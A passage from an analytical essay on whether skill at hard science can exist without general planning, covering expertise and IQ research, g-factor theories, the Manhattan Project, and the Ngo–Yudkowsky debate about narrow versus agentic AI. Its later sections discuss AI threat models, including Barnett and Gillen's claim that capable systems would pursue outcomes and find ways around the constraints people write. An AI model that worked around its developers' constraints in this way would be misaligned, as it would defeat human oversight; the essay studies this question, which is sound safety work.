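| Chess players | Participants in five studies | 120.5 | About 100 in the general population |
| Korean Go experts | 17 | 93.1 | 100.8 for people who knew the rules |
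| Expert racegoers | 14 | 100.8 | 99.3 for other regular racegoers |

The chess players scored higher than about nine in ten people, but this does not prove that chess requires such scores, since intelligent people may be more likely to take it up or keep playing. The Go players and racegoers are better evidence that people can acquire some complex skills without high general ability, though there were only 31 of them in total.

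Intelligence still matters in work that keeps presenting new problems. Hambrick and colleagues find consistent evidence that it predicts how well people do their jobs, even after long experience. They also describe an experiment in which pianists played music they had not seen before. Hours of practice accounted for 45% of the differences in how well they played, and working memory for another 7%. Working memory helped highly practised pianists as much as less practised ones.

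A 2012 study by Hambrick and other researchers gave the opposite result. They had geologists map the rock beneath an area of Montana. Spatial ability helped those who knew little geology, but made little difference to those who knew a lot. So knowledge can sometimes make up for general ability in scientific work too, at least in a task that uses established methods. An inventor of a decisive technology would probably face more problems that have no established method, and would be less able to rely on knowledge in place of general ability.

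### Why practice in one field rarely helps in another

People often hope that learning chess or music will make children better at thinking in general. Psychologists use the term "far transfer" for improvement in one domain caused by training in a very different one. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet have tested for far transfer by combining the results of many experiments.

In 2016, Sala and Gobet analysed 24 studies of chess lessons for schoolchildren. Children who had the lessons scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than other children on tests of mathematics, reading and general mental ability. Most of the studies compared chess lessons with ordinary schooling, so the difference may not be due to far transfer. Children may try harder because they are part of an exciting new project, and their teachers may expect more of them. A better experiment would give the comparison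 group another new activity, such as draughts.

Sala and Gobet reviewed experiments on chess, music and working-memory training in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017). The benefits were smaller in better-designed experiments and close to zero in those with an active comparison group. In 2019, they and several colleagues combined the results of earlier meta-analyses and again found essentially no far transfer after accounting for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results. Training did improve performance on tasks similar to the ones people had practised.

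Chunking helps explain these results. If a chess player mainly learns patterns of chess pieces, little of that learning could improve their reading. The racegoers are a more surprising example, because the new task required the same reasoning as the old one. In *A day at the stock market*, Ceci, Rosenblum and de Bruyn report that such knowledge did not carry over to unfamiliar situations until someone pointed out the similarities.

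These results count against the view that mastering any hard task makes a person better at hard tasks in general. But they are weaker evidence about machines, because a child who starts chess lessons can already reason, remember instructions and pursue a goal. The child uses these abilities in the lessons and may not need to improve them. A machine that starts without them would have to acquire whatever general abilities the task requires during training. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob's estimate also suggests that broad education can raise general ability in people, even if chess lessons do not. A large language model's training covers nearly every subject that people write about, so it resembles a broad education more than chess lessons.

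### What experts lack

Most experts could probably have learned another field, and some have changed fields with great success. Francis Crick trained as a physicist and designed naval mines during the Second World War. He took up biology at about 30, and at 36 he worked out the structure of DNA with James Watson.

It may still be too late for an adult to reach the highest level in a new field. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a study in which 24% of players who started chess by age 12 reached international level, compared with 2% of those who started later. The late starters may have been less committed, but people probably also become slower to learn some skills as they age. So an expert who could once have mastered many subjects may no longer be able to master all of them.

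Experts do not seem to lack general planning ability. Josef Unterrainer and colleagues gave the Tower of London test to 25 chess players and 25 people who did not play. The chess players solved more puzzles, especially the hard ones, but also took longer over them. In a second study, with a time limit, chess players did no better than other people. The players in the first study may have been more patient rather than better at planning, but neither result suggests that chess players plan badly. Becoming an expert also takes planning, because someone has to organise years of practice, find good teachers and notice which weaknesses to work on, though for a child that person may be a parent or coach.

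Most experts plan normally, so they do not support the first premise of the argument from savants. The racegoers with IQs in the low 80s come closest to supporting it, because people with lower fluid intelligence tend to plan less well, but Ceci and Liker did not test their planning.

Experts do at least show that someone can be superb in one field without *knowing* much about others. A machine might be narrow in the same way, but this would make it safer only until it acquired the missing knowledge.

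### Who planned the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is probably the clearest case of specialists doing something that changed the world. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944 and cost nearly two billion dollars. Many of its scientists were among the best in the world at one subject, but none could have built the bomb alone.

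People who were not physicists did much of the planning. Vannevar Bush, an engineer who directed American wartime research, persuaded President Roosevelt to support a full-scale programme. General Leslie Groves, an army engineer who had overseen the construction of the Pentagon, took charge in September 1942. He bought the land and the uranium, hired companies to build the factories, and chose Robert Oppenheimer, a physicist who had never run a large organisation, to direct the laboratory at Los Alamos.

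Their hardest decisions came when nobody knew what would work. A uranium bomb needed uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, and the several ways to separate it were all unproven. The project's leaders pursued more than one at once and also built reactors to make plutonium. When no separation plant performed well enough alone, Groves and his staff ran three kinds of plant in sequence, each enriching the uranium further for the next.

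In 1944, a group led by the physicist Emilio Segrè discovered that plutonium from the reactors split spontaneously too often for the planned bomb. The bomb would have blown itself apart before its two pieces of plutonium had fully come together. Oppenheimer abandoned the design and within weeks reorganised the laboratory around a different one, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium from all sides. General planning includes revising a plan in this way when a discovery makes years of work useless.

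Many other people contributed without knowing the plan. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women, many just out of high school, watched dials and adjusted knobs on the machines that separated uranium by magnetism. Most learned what they had been making only after the bombing of Hiroshima. Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, recalled that the women produced more than a team of scientists on the same machines, because the scientists kept stopping to investigate every small fluctuation.

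These operators are the project's best example of useful work with little planning, but other people had designed the machines and written the operators' instructions. The leading specialists did a lot of planning themselves. George Kistiakowsky, the chemist who led the work on explosives for the plutonium bomb, had to direct hundreds of people and thousands of tests on a problem that nobody had solved. An AI system with his knowledge of explosives but no ability to plan could have answered some of his questions, though it could not have replaced him unless someone else had worked out which questions to ask.

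The Manhattan Project therefore supports a weaker version of the argument from savants. Someone without an overall plan can do work that a world-altering task needs, if other people have the plan. A narrow AI system might contribute in the same way to a project that humans direct. But people would have to break the problem into pieces the system could solve, and understand its answers well enough to choose the next step. Yudkowsky's claim is about acts that people cannot work out for themselves, which are the hardest to divide this way.

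### The growing burden of knowledge

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones argues that such projects need so many specialists because each generation of inventors has more to learn before it can add anything new. People can respond by studying for longer or by specialising more narrowly, but if they specialise, they need to work with others who know the rest of the subject. No two people know enough to design a modern airliner, although two brothers could design and build a working aeroplane in 1903.

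Jones tested this explanation with records of American patents. Over the last quarter of the twentieth century, inventors' average age at their first patent rose by more than half a year per decade, and the average team grew by about 17% per decade. Inventors also became less likely to move between fields. Stefan Wuchty, Jones and Brian Uzzi reported in 2007 that research teams had grown too, from an average of 1.9 authors per paper to 3.5 in 45 years. Cheaper travel and communication may explain some of the growth in teams, but they do not explain why inventors start later.

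If Jones is right, experts are narrow largely because people learn slowly and have only one working life. Those limits apply much less to machines. Developers can train one system on the literature of every field at once and then run as many copies of it as they can afford. They could still choose to build narrow systems for safety, but they would give up the advantage of training across fields.

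## The general factor in human test scores

Chess skill correlates only weakly with intelligence tests, but ordinary mental tests correlate with one another much more strongly. People who know more words than average also tend to be better at rotating shapes in their heads, continuing number series and repeating lists backwards. Psychologists call the positive correlations among all mental tests the positive manifold. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, call it perhaps the most replicated result in psychology.

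The argument from correlation starts from this finding, but psychologists disagree about what causes it.

### Spearman's schoolchildren

The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported the pattern in 1904, in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*. He tested children at a village school to find the smallest differences in pitch, brightness and weight they could detect. He compared the results with a ranking of their cleverness at school and with rankings of their common sense by the two oldest pupils. He had better data from a preparatory school for Harrow, where he used examination results in four subjects, adjusted for age, along with a pitch test and a ranking of musical ability for the 22 boys who took music lessons.

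All 15 correlations among these six measures were positive, from 0.40 to 0.83. Musical ability correlated less with the pitch test (0.40) than with mathematics (0.51). Spearman concluded that dissimilar mental activities correlate only because they all depend on a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", which he did not try to identify.

Four of his measures are enough to show how a general factor comes out of such a table.

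| | Classics | English | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.78 | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.64 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Suppose that a single factor, *g*, accounts for all these correlations. Each subject then has a "loading", which is its own correlation with *g*. If nothing else connects two subjects, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings:

classics × mathematics = 0.70

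classics × music = 0.63

mathematics × music = 0.51

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives the square of the loading for classics, which is 0.70 × 0.63 / 0.51 = 0.865, so the loading is 0.93. Mathematics then has a loading of 0.70 / 0.93 = 0.75, and music has a loading of 0.68.

Three loadings can usually be made to fit three correlations, so testing a single factor requires a fourth subject. English correlates with classics at 0.78, which gives it a loading of 0.84. The single factor then predicts correlations of 0.63 between English and mathematics and 0.57 between English and music. Spearman observed 0.64 and 0.51, so one loading for each subject comes close to reproducing the whole table.

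Squaring the loadings shows that *g* accounts for 86% of the differences in classics and 46% of those in music. The average over the four subjects is 65%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), a paper mainly about language models, gives a typical range of 40 to 60% for people. The average here is higher, perhaps because most of these measures came from the same kind of school examination.

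For larger sets of tests, a computer finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. If *n* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, this sum captures a share of

(1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.4, the first principal component accounts for 46% of the variance in scores. A share of 40 to 60% corresponds to correlations between about 0.33 and 0.56.

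Kovacs and Conway stress that whenever all the correlations in a table are positive, this procedure will produce a general factor on which every test has a positive loading. Finding *g* in a set of scores therefore adds nothing to the discovery that the scores correlate positively. Krakauer accordingly distinguishes psychometric *g*, the statistical summary, from psychological *g*, a real capacity that would explain it. Only the second is seriously disputed, and psychologists have argued about it for over a century.

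### Carroll's three levels

A single general factor, *g*, does not fully explain the correlations between test scores. Vocabulary and reading comprehension correlate more strongly with each other than either does with mental rotation, even after allowing for *g*. In 1993 the psychologist John Carroll published a survey of more than 460 datasets and arranged human abilities in three levels. The bottom level contains narrow abilities, each measured by a few similar tests. The middle level contains broad abilities such as fluid intelligence, stored knowledge, visual and spatial ability, and speed. The general factor is at the top because the broad abilities also correlate with one another.

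General planning is hard to place in this hierarchy because the tests used to measure it take minutes, while planning a research programme takes years. The argument from correlation assumes that general planning correlates with other abilities about as strongly as they correlate with one another. The little evidence available suggests that it correlates less strongly. Kovacs and Conway cite studies in which the Tower of Hanoi correlated fairly weakly with card sorting, working memory and other tests of executive functions. The Hotel Task also correlated weakly with fluid intelligence, though such short tests may understate how strongly planning correlates with other abilities.

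### What a correlation allows

Suppose two abilities correlate at *r* and scores on both follow a bell curve. People who score 3 standard deviations above average on one ability, a level about one person in 740 reaches, will on average score 3*r* standard deviations above average on the other. Their scores on the second ability will vary around that point with a standard deviation √(1 − *r*²) times that of the whole population. The chance that one of them is below average on the second ability is the area of the bell curve more than 3*r* / √(1 − *r*²) standard deviations below its centre.

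| Correlation | Expected level on the second ability | Chance of being below average | Chance of being at least 2 standard deviations below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 above average | 17% | About 1 in 850 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 above average | 4% | About 1 in 38,000 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 above average | 0.003% | Less than 1 in a trillion |

At a correlation of 0.3, well over a million people alive today would be exceptional at one ability and below average at the other. So people can have very uneven abilities despite the positive manifold. But someone slightly below average at planning can still manage a career or organise a conspiracy, so the last column matters more for the argument from savants. Its figures fall much faster as the correlation rises.

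The best musician at the preparatory school was "far from standing high intellectually", and Spearman remarked that lunatic asylums often held a surprising amount of musical talent. He saw that such exceptions did not threaten his theory, because a correlation is only a tendency. There will be exceptions, and their number can be predicted. His formula for the number of unintelligent musicians, like the table, is based on a bell curve.

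That assumption fits savants poorly. Bell curves arise when many small influences add up, but a savant's profile may come from one or two large ones, such as a brain injury or ten years of obsessive practice. Suppose a condition affects one person in 1,000 and puts their planning about 2 standard deviations below average, and that 5% of those affected practise some skill until they are 3 standard deviations above average. In a population of a million, 50 people would reach that level of skill with the condition and about 1,350 without it. Nearly 4% of the most skilled people would then plan very badly, instead of the tiny fraction in the table. Yet the condition is so rare that it would lower a correlation of 0.5 between planning and the skill by less than 0.01.

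A correlation measured in the general population is therefore very weak evidence of how common savants are, though it is more informative about people whose abilities developed in the ordinary way.

### One common cause

Spearman came to think of *g* as a kind of mental energy that all mental work uses. The psychologist Arthur Jensen, its best-known later defender, thought it reflected differences in how quickly or efficiently people's brains carry out every mental process. He insisted that *g* itself "is not a mental or cognitive process" like memory or perception.

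As evidence for a common cause, Krakauer notes that the general factors from different researchers' sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95. General factors also predict success at school and at work. But the correlations would also be high under several rival theories, because a broad enough set of tests averages out the peculiarities of each test.

The main difficulty is that nobody has found the cause. The condition of the brain's white matter, the wiring that connects its regions, is a promising candidate, but Kovacs and Conway report that it accounts for only about 10% of the differences in *g*. They also point out that scores on some tests of fluid intelligence have risen by as much as 15 IQ points in a generation, while scores for vocabulary and mental arithmetic rose only two or three points in half a century. If a single ability had improved, both sets of scores should have risen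 together.

Kovacs and Conway think brain damage is the strongest evidence against a general ability, because it can produce a double dissociation between spatial and verbal abilities. This is a good argument against a single ability that accounts for all test performance, but a weaker one against Jensen's version, in which the general factor is more like a house's electricity supply. A poor supply affects every appliance, but one appliance can still break while the others keep working.

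If Jensen was right, a person who is exceptionally good at science would usually plan well too, because an efficient brain helps with both. Planning alone could still fail after damage to parts of the brain used only for planning.

His theory supports the claim that a machine skilled at science must be able to plan less than it seems to. A faster processor improves both a chess program and a payroll program, but the chess program still can't run payroll. If *g* is something like speed, people's abilities correlate because all healthy people have roughly the same set of abilities and differ in how efficiently those abilities run. A machine might have the speed but lack some of the abilities, including planning.

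### Many small processes

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear without any general ability. He supposed that the mind contains many small, independent processes, which he later called bonds, and that each test uses a sample of them. Two tests correlate if their samples overlap.

Suppose there are 100 such processes, equally important and unrelated to one another, and each test uses 50 of them chosen at random. Any two tests will share about 25 processes, which is half of what determines each score, so the scores will correlate at about 0.5. Ten such tests would yield a general factor that accounts for about 55% of the differences between people's scores, which is within the range psychologists usually find. But each process has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being used by all ten tests, so probably none of the 100 is.

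David Bartholomew and colleagues proved in 2009 that no statistical analysis of the scores can distinguish Thomson's theory from a single common cause. Other evidence can, and *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) lists three objections to Thomson's theory that Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck raised. Some very narrow tests load highly on *g*, though under the theory they should use few processes. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards should share many processes, but scores on the two tasks correlate only modestly. Brain damage often causes very specific losses, whereas damage to widely shared processes should cause general ones.

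The third objection depends on Thomson's assumption that samples are random and spread across the whole brain. If a test uses processes that are close together, damage in one place can affect that test much more than another.

In Thomson's theory, how far a skill can be separated from planning depends on how many processes they share. If each uses 50 processes and they share 25, a person could lose the 25 that only planning uses and keep the skill intact. Planning would be badly damaged but would keep half of its processes. This is a numerical example of Chater's point about shared mechanisms.

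### Abilities that help one another grow

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed that abilities start out unrelated and come to correlate because each helps the others develop, a process they call mutualism, after the term in biology. A child with a better short-term memory learns good strategies more easily, and good strategies make better use of short-term memory. Language and reasoning help each other in the same way. The researchers compare the mind to a lake. Lakes with clear water may also have more plants and more kinds of fish, but biologists don't need to assume that a single hidden quality causes all three.

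Their model describes how each ability grows:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the current level of ability i, aᵢ is how fast it grows, and Kᵢ is the level it would reach alone. Mᵢⱼ is the amount of help it gets from ability j, and the sum covers all the other abilities. Growth stops when each ability has reached its own limit plus the help it receives:

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. They drew each person's limit for each ability independently at random, with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. When the abilities did not help one another, their final levels did not correlate. When every ability helped every other with a strength (M) of 0.05, the final levels correlated at about 0.5 and yielded a strong general factor. The pattern was almost the same when they removed the mutual help and instead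 made the limits correlate, to represent a common cause.

Mutualism fits some facts about children. Tests in the first three years of life hardly predict intelligence at 18, and one study found much weaker correlations among infants' abilities than psychologists usually find in older children. A fixed common cause would not obviously produce either result. But mutualism does not by itself explain why the tests most closely related to *g* also tend to be the most heritable. To reproduce that pattern, van der Maas and colleagues had to add small genetic correlations between the limits, which reintroduces a little of the common cause they wanted to avoid.

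The model can accommodate the failure of far transfer because it predicts that improving one ability will improve the others only slightly. Raising one ability's limit by a standard deviation raises that ability by 0.84 standard deviations and each of the others by 0.14, and experiments on chess lessons or memory training could easily miss a benefit that small.

Under mutualism, losing an ability to brain injury has different effects from never developing it. Like Davies, van der Maas and colleagues think that abilities which needed each other during development may later work independently, so an adult with a brain injury might lose only one. But someone who never develops an ability also misses the help it would have given the others. In the simulation, the 16 abilities reach an average level of 12. If one never develops, the same equations put the other 15 at an average of 10, a drop of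 about three times the standard deviation of people's final levels. If planning helps other abilities as much as the simulation assumes, a person who never learned to plan would be at a severe disadvantage in everything else.

Real abilities do not all help one another equally, and some compete. Van der Maas and colleagues mention that becoming an expert at chess may leave no time to specialise in anything else. A general factor still appears in their model even if a minority of the connections are harmful. A savant who practised one skill and neglected the rest would fit this version of the model, provided the skill depended little on the neglected abilities.

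### Overlapping executive processes

Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory is a modern theory similar to Thomson's. They also think that each test uses many processes and that tests correlate because these overlap, but they don't think the overlap is random. A vocabulary test and a mental rotation test use different specialised processes, yet both require people to keep the goal in mind, ignore distractions and notice mistakes. Almost every demanding test uses some of these executive processes.

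They treat executive processes as a bottleneck. In their model, the chance of solving a problem is the chance of meeting its executive demands multiplied by the chance of meeting its specialised ones, so great strength in one cannot make up for weakness in the other. For example, suppose two people can each meet the specialised demands of a spatial problem 90% of the time and those of a verbal problem 50% of the time. If the first person meets the executive demands 95% of the time, they will solve 86% of the spatial problems and 48% of the verbal ones. If the second meets them only 20% of the time, they will solve just 18% and 10%, despite having the same spatial ability.

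On this view *g* is an index and does not cause anything. It is like a measure of general health that combines blood pressure, eyesight and fitness. Kovacs and Conway (2019) likewise regard IQ as an index that summarizes several specific abilities.

Some of Kovacs and Conway's best evidence comes from working memory. In two reviews they cite, people's scores on remembering words while doing another task correlate with fluid intelligence at between 0.72 and 0.85. Scores on repeating a list of words are a much weaker predictor. In *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (2023), people did worse on a difficult pattern-completion test when a second task occupied their executive processes, but not when it occupied only their verbal or visual memory.

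John Duncan's experiments on "goal neglect" connect the theory more closely to planning. Volunteers watched two streams of letters and digits and read aloud the letters on one side. Near the end of each trial, a plus or minus sign told them which side to watch next. Some people ignored the sign, though they could explain the rule before and after the test. Duncan found this in almost everyone whose fluid intelligence was more than one standard deviation below average, and in hardly anyone above average. People who ignored the sign performed normally once the experimenter pointed out their errors after each trial, much as occasional sounds helped brain-damaged patients with the Hotel Task.

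If the theory is right, someone with weak executive processes can excel only at tasks that demand little of those processes. Practice can reduce the demand, and Kovacs and Conway note that performance on simple tasks depends less on fluid intelligence once it becomes automatic. That fits savants' skills, which mostly involve stable material and a lot of repetition. Inventing a decisive technology would keep presenting unfamiliar problems, so weak executive processes would still limit performance. This theory therefore poses the most difficulty for the argument from savants, although it also denies the existence of general intelligence most firmly.

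One way around this is for a person to be poor at planning but good at the other executive processes, which the low correlations between tests of these processes suggest is possible. Whether such a person could still do difficult work depends on whether a strong executive process can compensate for a weak one, and accounts of the theory differ on this. Kovacs and Conway's formula allows compensation within a domain, and treats executive processes as one domain. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* (2021) describes the theory as ruling out compensation among general processes. If compensation is possible, a scientist with poor planning might get by on excellent concentration, but if it isn't, poor planning would limit the scientist's performance on any task that requires planning.

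Van der Maas and colleagues suspect, probably rightly, that a full explanation of the positive manifold will combine several of these theories. Brain efficiency, shared processes and abilities that strengthen each other during childhood could all contribute. The argument from correlation assumes a single cause. If there are several partial causes, we would need a separate reason to expect each one in machines.

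### Whether abilities come apart at the top

Spearman claimed in 1927 that mental tests correlate less strongly among more able people. He called this a law of diminishing returns, though psychologists now usually call it ability differentiation. If he was right, the correlation in the general population overstates the correlation among the exceptional people who matter most here. For someone three standard deviations above average on one ability, a fall in the correlation from 0.5 to 0.3 would raise the chance of being below average on a second from 4% to 17%, assuming normally distributed scores.

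Kovacs and Conway accept the effect and cite several studies that found it. They add that *g* explains less of the variation in countries with higher average test scores, and that correlations between tests have weakened as scores have risen over the generations. Van der Maas and colleagues are more doubtful, reporting that researchers have not replicated the effect consistently.

The effect is difficult to measure. If a vocabulary test is too easy for able people, they will all score near the maximum, and their scores will vary too little to correlate with other tests. Restriction of range, which complicated the studies of experts, also lowers correlations in any group chosen for its high scores. A fair comparison needs groups with equally spread-out scores and tests hard enough for the able group, and many studies may not have had both.

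Even if the effect is real, it may not help the argument from savants. Process overlap theory explains it by supposing that able people nearly always meet a test's executive demands, so the remaining differences between them come from their specialised abilities. Abilities would then correlate less strongly among able people because these people had sufficient executive processes, including those used in planning. A brilliant mathematician might be poor at languages, but would not have weak executive processes.

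### Differences between people and the parts of one mind

A correlation across people describes how they differ and does not directly describe any one of them. Kovacs and Conway imagine the last survivor of a meteor strike, who would still have mental abilities and limitations but would not have *g*, because there would be nobody left to differ from. Jensen similarly said that a researcher could discover a mental process by observing one person, but a factor only by observing several. Psychologists have long studied mental processes and differences between people separately. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, trace this divide to a 1957 paper by Lee Cronbach and argue that theories of intelligence need to connect the two.

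Abilities can therefore be correlated across people without relying on the same part of the mind. If John has a larger vocabulary than most people, he is probably also better than most at mental rotation, but this does not show that he used one general ability for both. Under mutualism, two people can reach the same overall score for different reasons, one because of an excellent memory and the other because of a gift for language.

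The opposite mistake matters more for the argument about machines. A process can be essential to a task and not show up in the correlations. Kovacs and Conway give the example of a reasoning test made of coloured shapes. Solving it requires telling red from green, but almost everybody can do that, so differences in colour vision explain almost none of the differences in scores. Among people with impaired colour vision, those differences may explain a lot.

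Some basic ability to plan may be like colour vision in this respect. Perhaps nobody can do original science without being able to hold a goal for months and change course when an approach fails. If every scientist in a study could do this well enough, planning would correlate only weakly with scientific achievement, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that science doesn't need it. So a weak correlation with planning doesn't show that a skill can exist without it, just as a strong one doesn't show that the two rely on the same mechanisms.

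Savants are statistically compatible with *g*. A general factor that accounts for about half of the differences between people leaves the other half for specialised abilities, practice and unusual development. Savants matter more because some of them may lack an ability that nearly everyone else has, and studying them could reveal whether a task requires that ability. A single savant who demonstrably could not plan but did original work in science would be better evidence on whether science requires planning than the test scores of thousands of people who can plan.

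## Whether skill at hard science brings general planning with it

Nobody has found a savant who does original science and demonstrably cannot plan, so people who disagree about narrow AI have mostly argued about machines directly. In one of the fullest debates, held over two long written chat sessions in September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether an AI could be brilliant at science but poor at pursuing goals. Ngo thought it plausible that developers would build systems that understand the world far better than people do but are much less "agentic". He used the word to mean, roughly, having large-scale motives and being able to pursue them for a long time, so it covers both general planning and a motive to plan. Yudkowsky replied that people who expect such systems don't see how much understanding the world and pursuing goals have in common.

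The debate bears on the last two premises of the argument from savants. Premise 3 is that what is separable in humans is separable in machines, and premise 4 is that the separable competence is enough for a world-altering task.

### Red cars, blue cars and handaxes

Yudkowsky described hard problems as searches through many possible actions for one that leads to a good result. Proving a theorem, designing a car and winning an election can all be seen this way. He argued that a system that becomes good enough at one such search will have learned patterns of thought that also work in others.

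His example of the red and blue cars makes the same point on a small scale, since driving takes the same skill whatever the colour. Developers could train a system that drives red cars to refuse to drive blue ones, but it would still be able to drive them.

Yudkowsky pointed out that the human brain has regions that evolved for vision and for coordinating movement, but none that evolved for designing cars or nuclear power stations. People design both with faculties that helped their ancestors chip flint handaxes and outwit each other. He argued that knowing how mathematicians reuse their reasoning about tools and people makes it more plausible that an AI trained to prove theorems could go on to make tools and manipulate people.

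Yudkowsky also gave a reason to expect training to produce such general faculties. A hard problem contains many smaller ones, and he argued that training will often find a set of patterns that fit together and help with all of them before it finds a separate solution to each. Those patterns would also help with problems outside the training. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson had argued against him that AI systems would need separate training in many domains. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, counted heavily against Hanson's view, because a simple design trained to predict text had generalised more widely than even Yudkowsky had expected.

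The cars illustrate this view but don't support it, since paint has no effect on driving. Theorem-proving and political scheming might be more like driving a car and flying a helicopter, which many good drivers can't do. The argument from smaller problems is better because it explains why a general ability would appear, but how far it applies depends on how varied those problems are. If a system only ever proves theorems, the patterns that cover all its problems might not cover running a conspiracy.

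Yudkowsky's claim was about the first systems powerful enough to matter, which he expected people to build in a hurry with methods something like today's. He did not claim that narrow systems are impossible. He said engineers could build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5 if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

### Why general scientists might come first

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a similar concession in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He suspects that engineers could in principle build a system that matches smart humans at all the work of one hard science but lacks the basic machinery for reasoning about other sciences. But he very strongly expects them to find a general reasoner that can do the job before they learn how to build the narrow one. Human evolution happened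 that way, producing brains that can do astrophysics and pure mathematics although neither had ever helped anyone survive.

In a follow-up, *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, Bensinger connects science to planning more directly. A scientist could pursue far more questions than they have time for, so they have to spend nearly all their effort on the few that bear on the problem. He argues that if a system has to be strategic about its own thoughts, keeping it from being strategic about the outside world will be much harder.

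Game-playing programs seem to be a counterexample. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, was very selective about which moves it examined but made no plans about anything beyond the board. Bensinger answers that its rules of thumb could all be about Go, whereas somebody studying the physical world meets so many kinds of problem that their ways of deciding what to think about must be general. This is plausible for a whole science, but less so for a single well-defined question within one.

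In *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, Barnett and Gillen (2024), who worked at MIRI but speak only for themselves, connect skill at hard science with general planning. They consider AI systems that could carry out a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. Such a project allows an enormous number of courses of action, very few of which succeed. It also requires many different skills and keeps presenting new kinds of obstacles. People can write exact instructions for baking a cake, but for curing cancer they can only describe the result they want.

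They use information theory to define what it means to pursue a result. The mutual information between two things, written I, measures how much learning one of them tells you about the other. A goal concerns outcomes if

I(early actions; success | later state of the world) ≤ ε

where ε is a very small number. Once you know how things turned out, learning what the system did along the way tells you almost nothing more about whether it succeeded. A goal such as "this patient has no cancer in five years" fits the definition. A rule of conduct such as "never lie" has the opposite pattern:

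I(later state of the world; success | early actions and events) ≤ ε

Once you know everything the system said and did at the time, you can learn almost nothing more from later events about whether it followed the rule.

Barnett and Gillen then ask how a system could get past obstacles that its makers did not foresee. It could store a response to every possible obstacle in advance, or it could wait until an obstacle appears and work out a response that still leads to the desired outcome. They argue that the first method takes far too much computation and fails as soon as a new kind of obstacle appears. So a system that can finish such projects will behave, at least approximately, as though it is pursuing outcomes.

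How much computation the first method takes depends on whether the system can deal with obstacles separately. Suppose a project has 30 obstacles, each of which can take one of ten forms. Nobody could store a complete plan for each of the 10³⁰ possible combinations. But if the system can deal with each obstacle on its own, it needs only 300 stored responses. A large collection of narrow habits might therefore complete a long project. The habits would fail where one response affects another, or where nobody has met a similar obstacle before, as at Los Alamos when the reactor plutonium turned out to be unsuitable for the planned bomb.

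Barnett and Gillen's conclusion is also compatible with a system that pursues an outcome flexibly within one kind of work but doesn't plan well in every other kind. They accept that such a system might have firm constraints on its behaviour, though they expect a creative system to find ways around most constraints that people know how to write.

### Ngo's case for a scientist that does not plan

Ngo thought developers could train a machine to do science without training it to plan over long periods. Because natural selection often favored people who gained power over others but hardly favored skill at science, Ngo concluded that human brains are well suited to seeking power and poorly suited to research. It should therefore be much easier to build an AI that equals Einstein at science than one that is equally exceptional at taking over the world.

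He also thought that evolution gave people the emotions and rewards that drive them to pursue goals. Without these, he suggested, people would be much safer but not much worse at recognising patterns. On this view, ambition comes from a particular evolutionary history, which an AI trained to answer questions would not share.

Planning itself might depend on training in the same way. Ngo imagined a system that learns to do experiments lasting a few hours or days and becomes very good at finding patterns in the results. If it ran for a week or a month, it would forget what it was doing, because its training never rewarded the long-term memory needed to keep a purpose for that long.

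Yudkowsky agreed that limiting how far back a system can look is a sensible precaution, but doubted that the limit would hold. By his recollection, a language model called Transformer-XL trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) and then handled about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by a tenfold extension. Yet the same extension would take a system trained on three-day experiments to about a month, the point at which Ngo expected it to fail. Developers who wanted to rely on such a limit would have to measure it rather than infer it from the training.

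Ngo added in an essay later that month that chess, Go, the video game StarCraft and predicting protein shapes had all turned out to need much less general systems than people had expected. He thought the same would be true of theorem-proving, programming and many kinds of scientific research.

He also doubted that humans owe their ability to do science to some general faculty that apes lack. Human and chimpanzee brains are very similar, and the two species separated too recently for evolution to have redesigned much. He attributed the difference to bigger brains, small changes that make children attend to other people and imitate them, and a culture with a great deal to imitate. He claimed that a species with only a chimpanzee's general intelligence would do superhuman science if it were as well adapted to abstract reasoning as chimpanzees are to physical survival. Quintin Pope argues similarly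 in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) that human learning is much more specialised for ancestral problems than for modern ones, and that human brains probably differ from other primates' mainly in scale.

When the two men discussed the subject again, Yudkowsky said he found such a species hard to imagine. The thought experiment seems circular, because being adapted to abstract reasoning may be much the same as having general intelligence.

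Ngo also made a comparison with chimpanzees. He thought an AI trained only to answer questions would find acting effectively in the world about as hard as a chimpanzee would find learning science. Beth Barnes, another AI researcher, objected in a comment that predicting the world and influencing it have much more in common than chimpanzee life and science do. Her objection seems right. A chimpanzee has almost none of the abilities it would need for chemistry, but a system that can accurately answer "What would happen if I did this?" already has much of what it needs to choose an action.

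### What human scientists can tell us about machines

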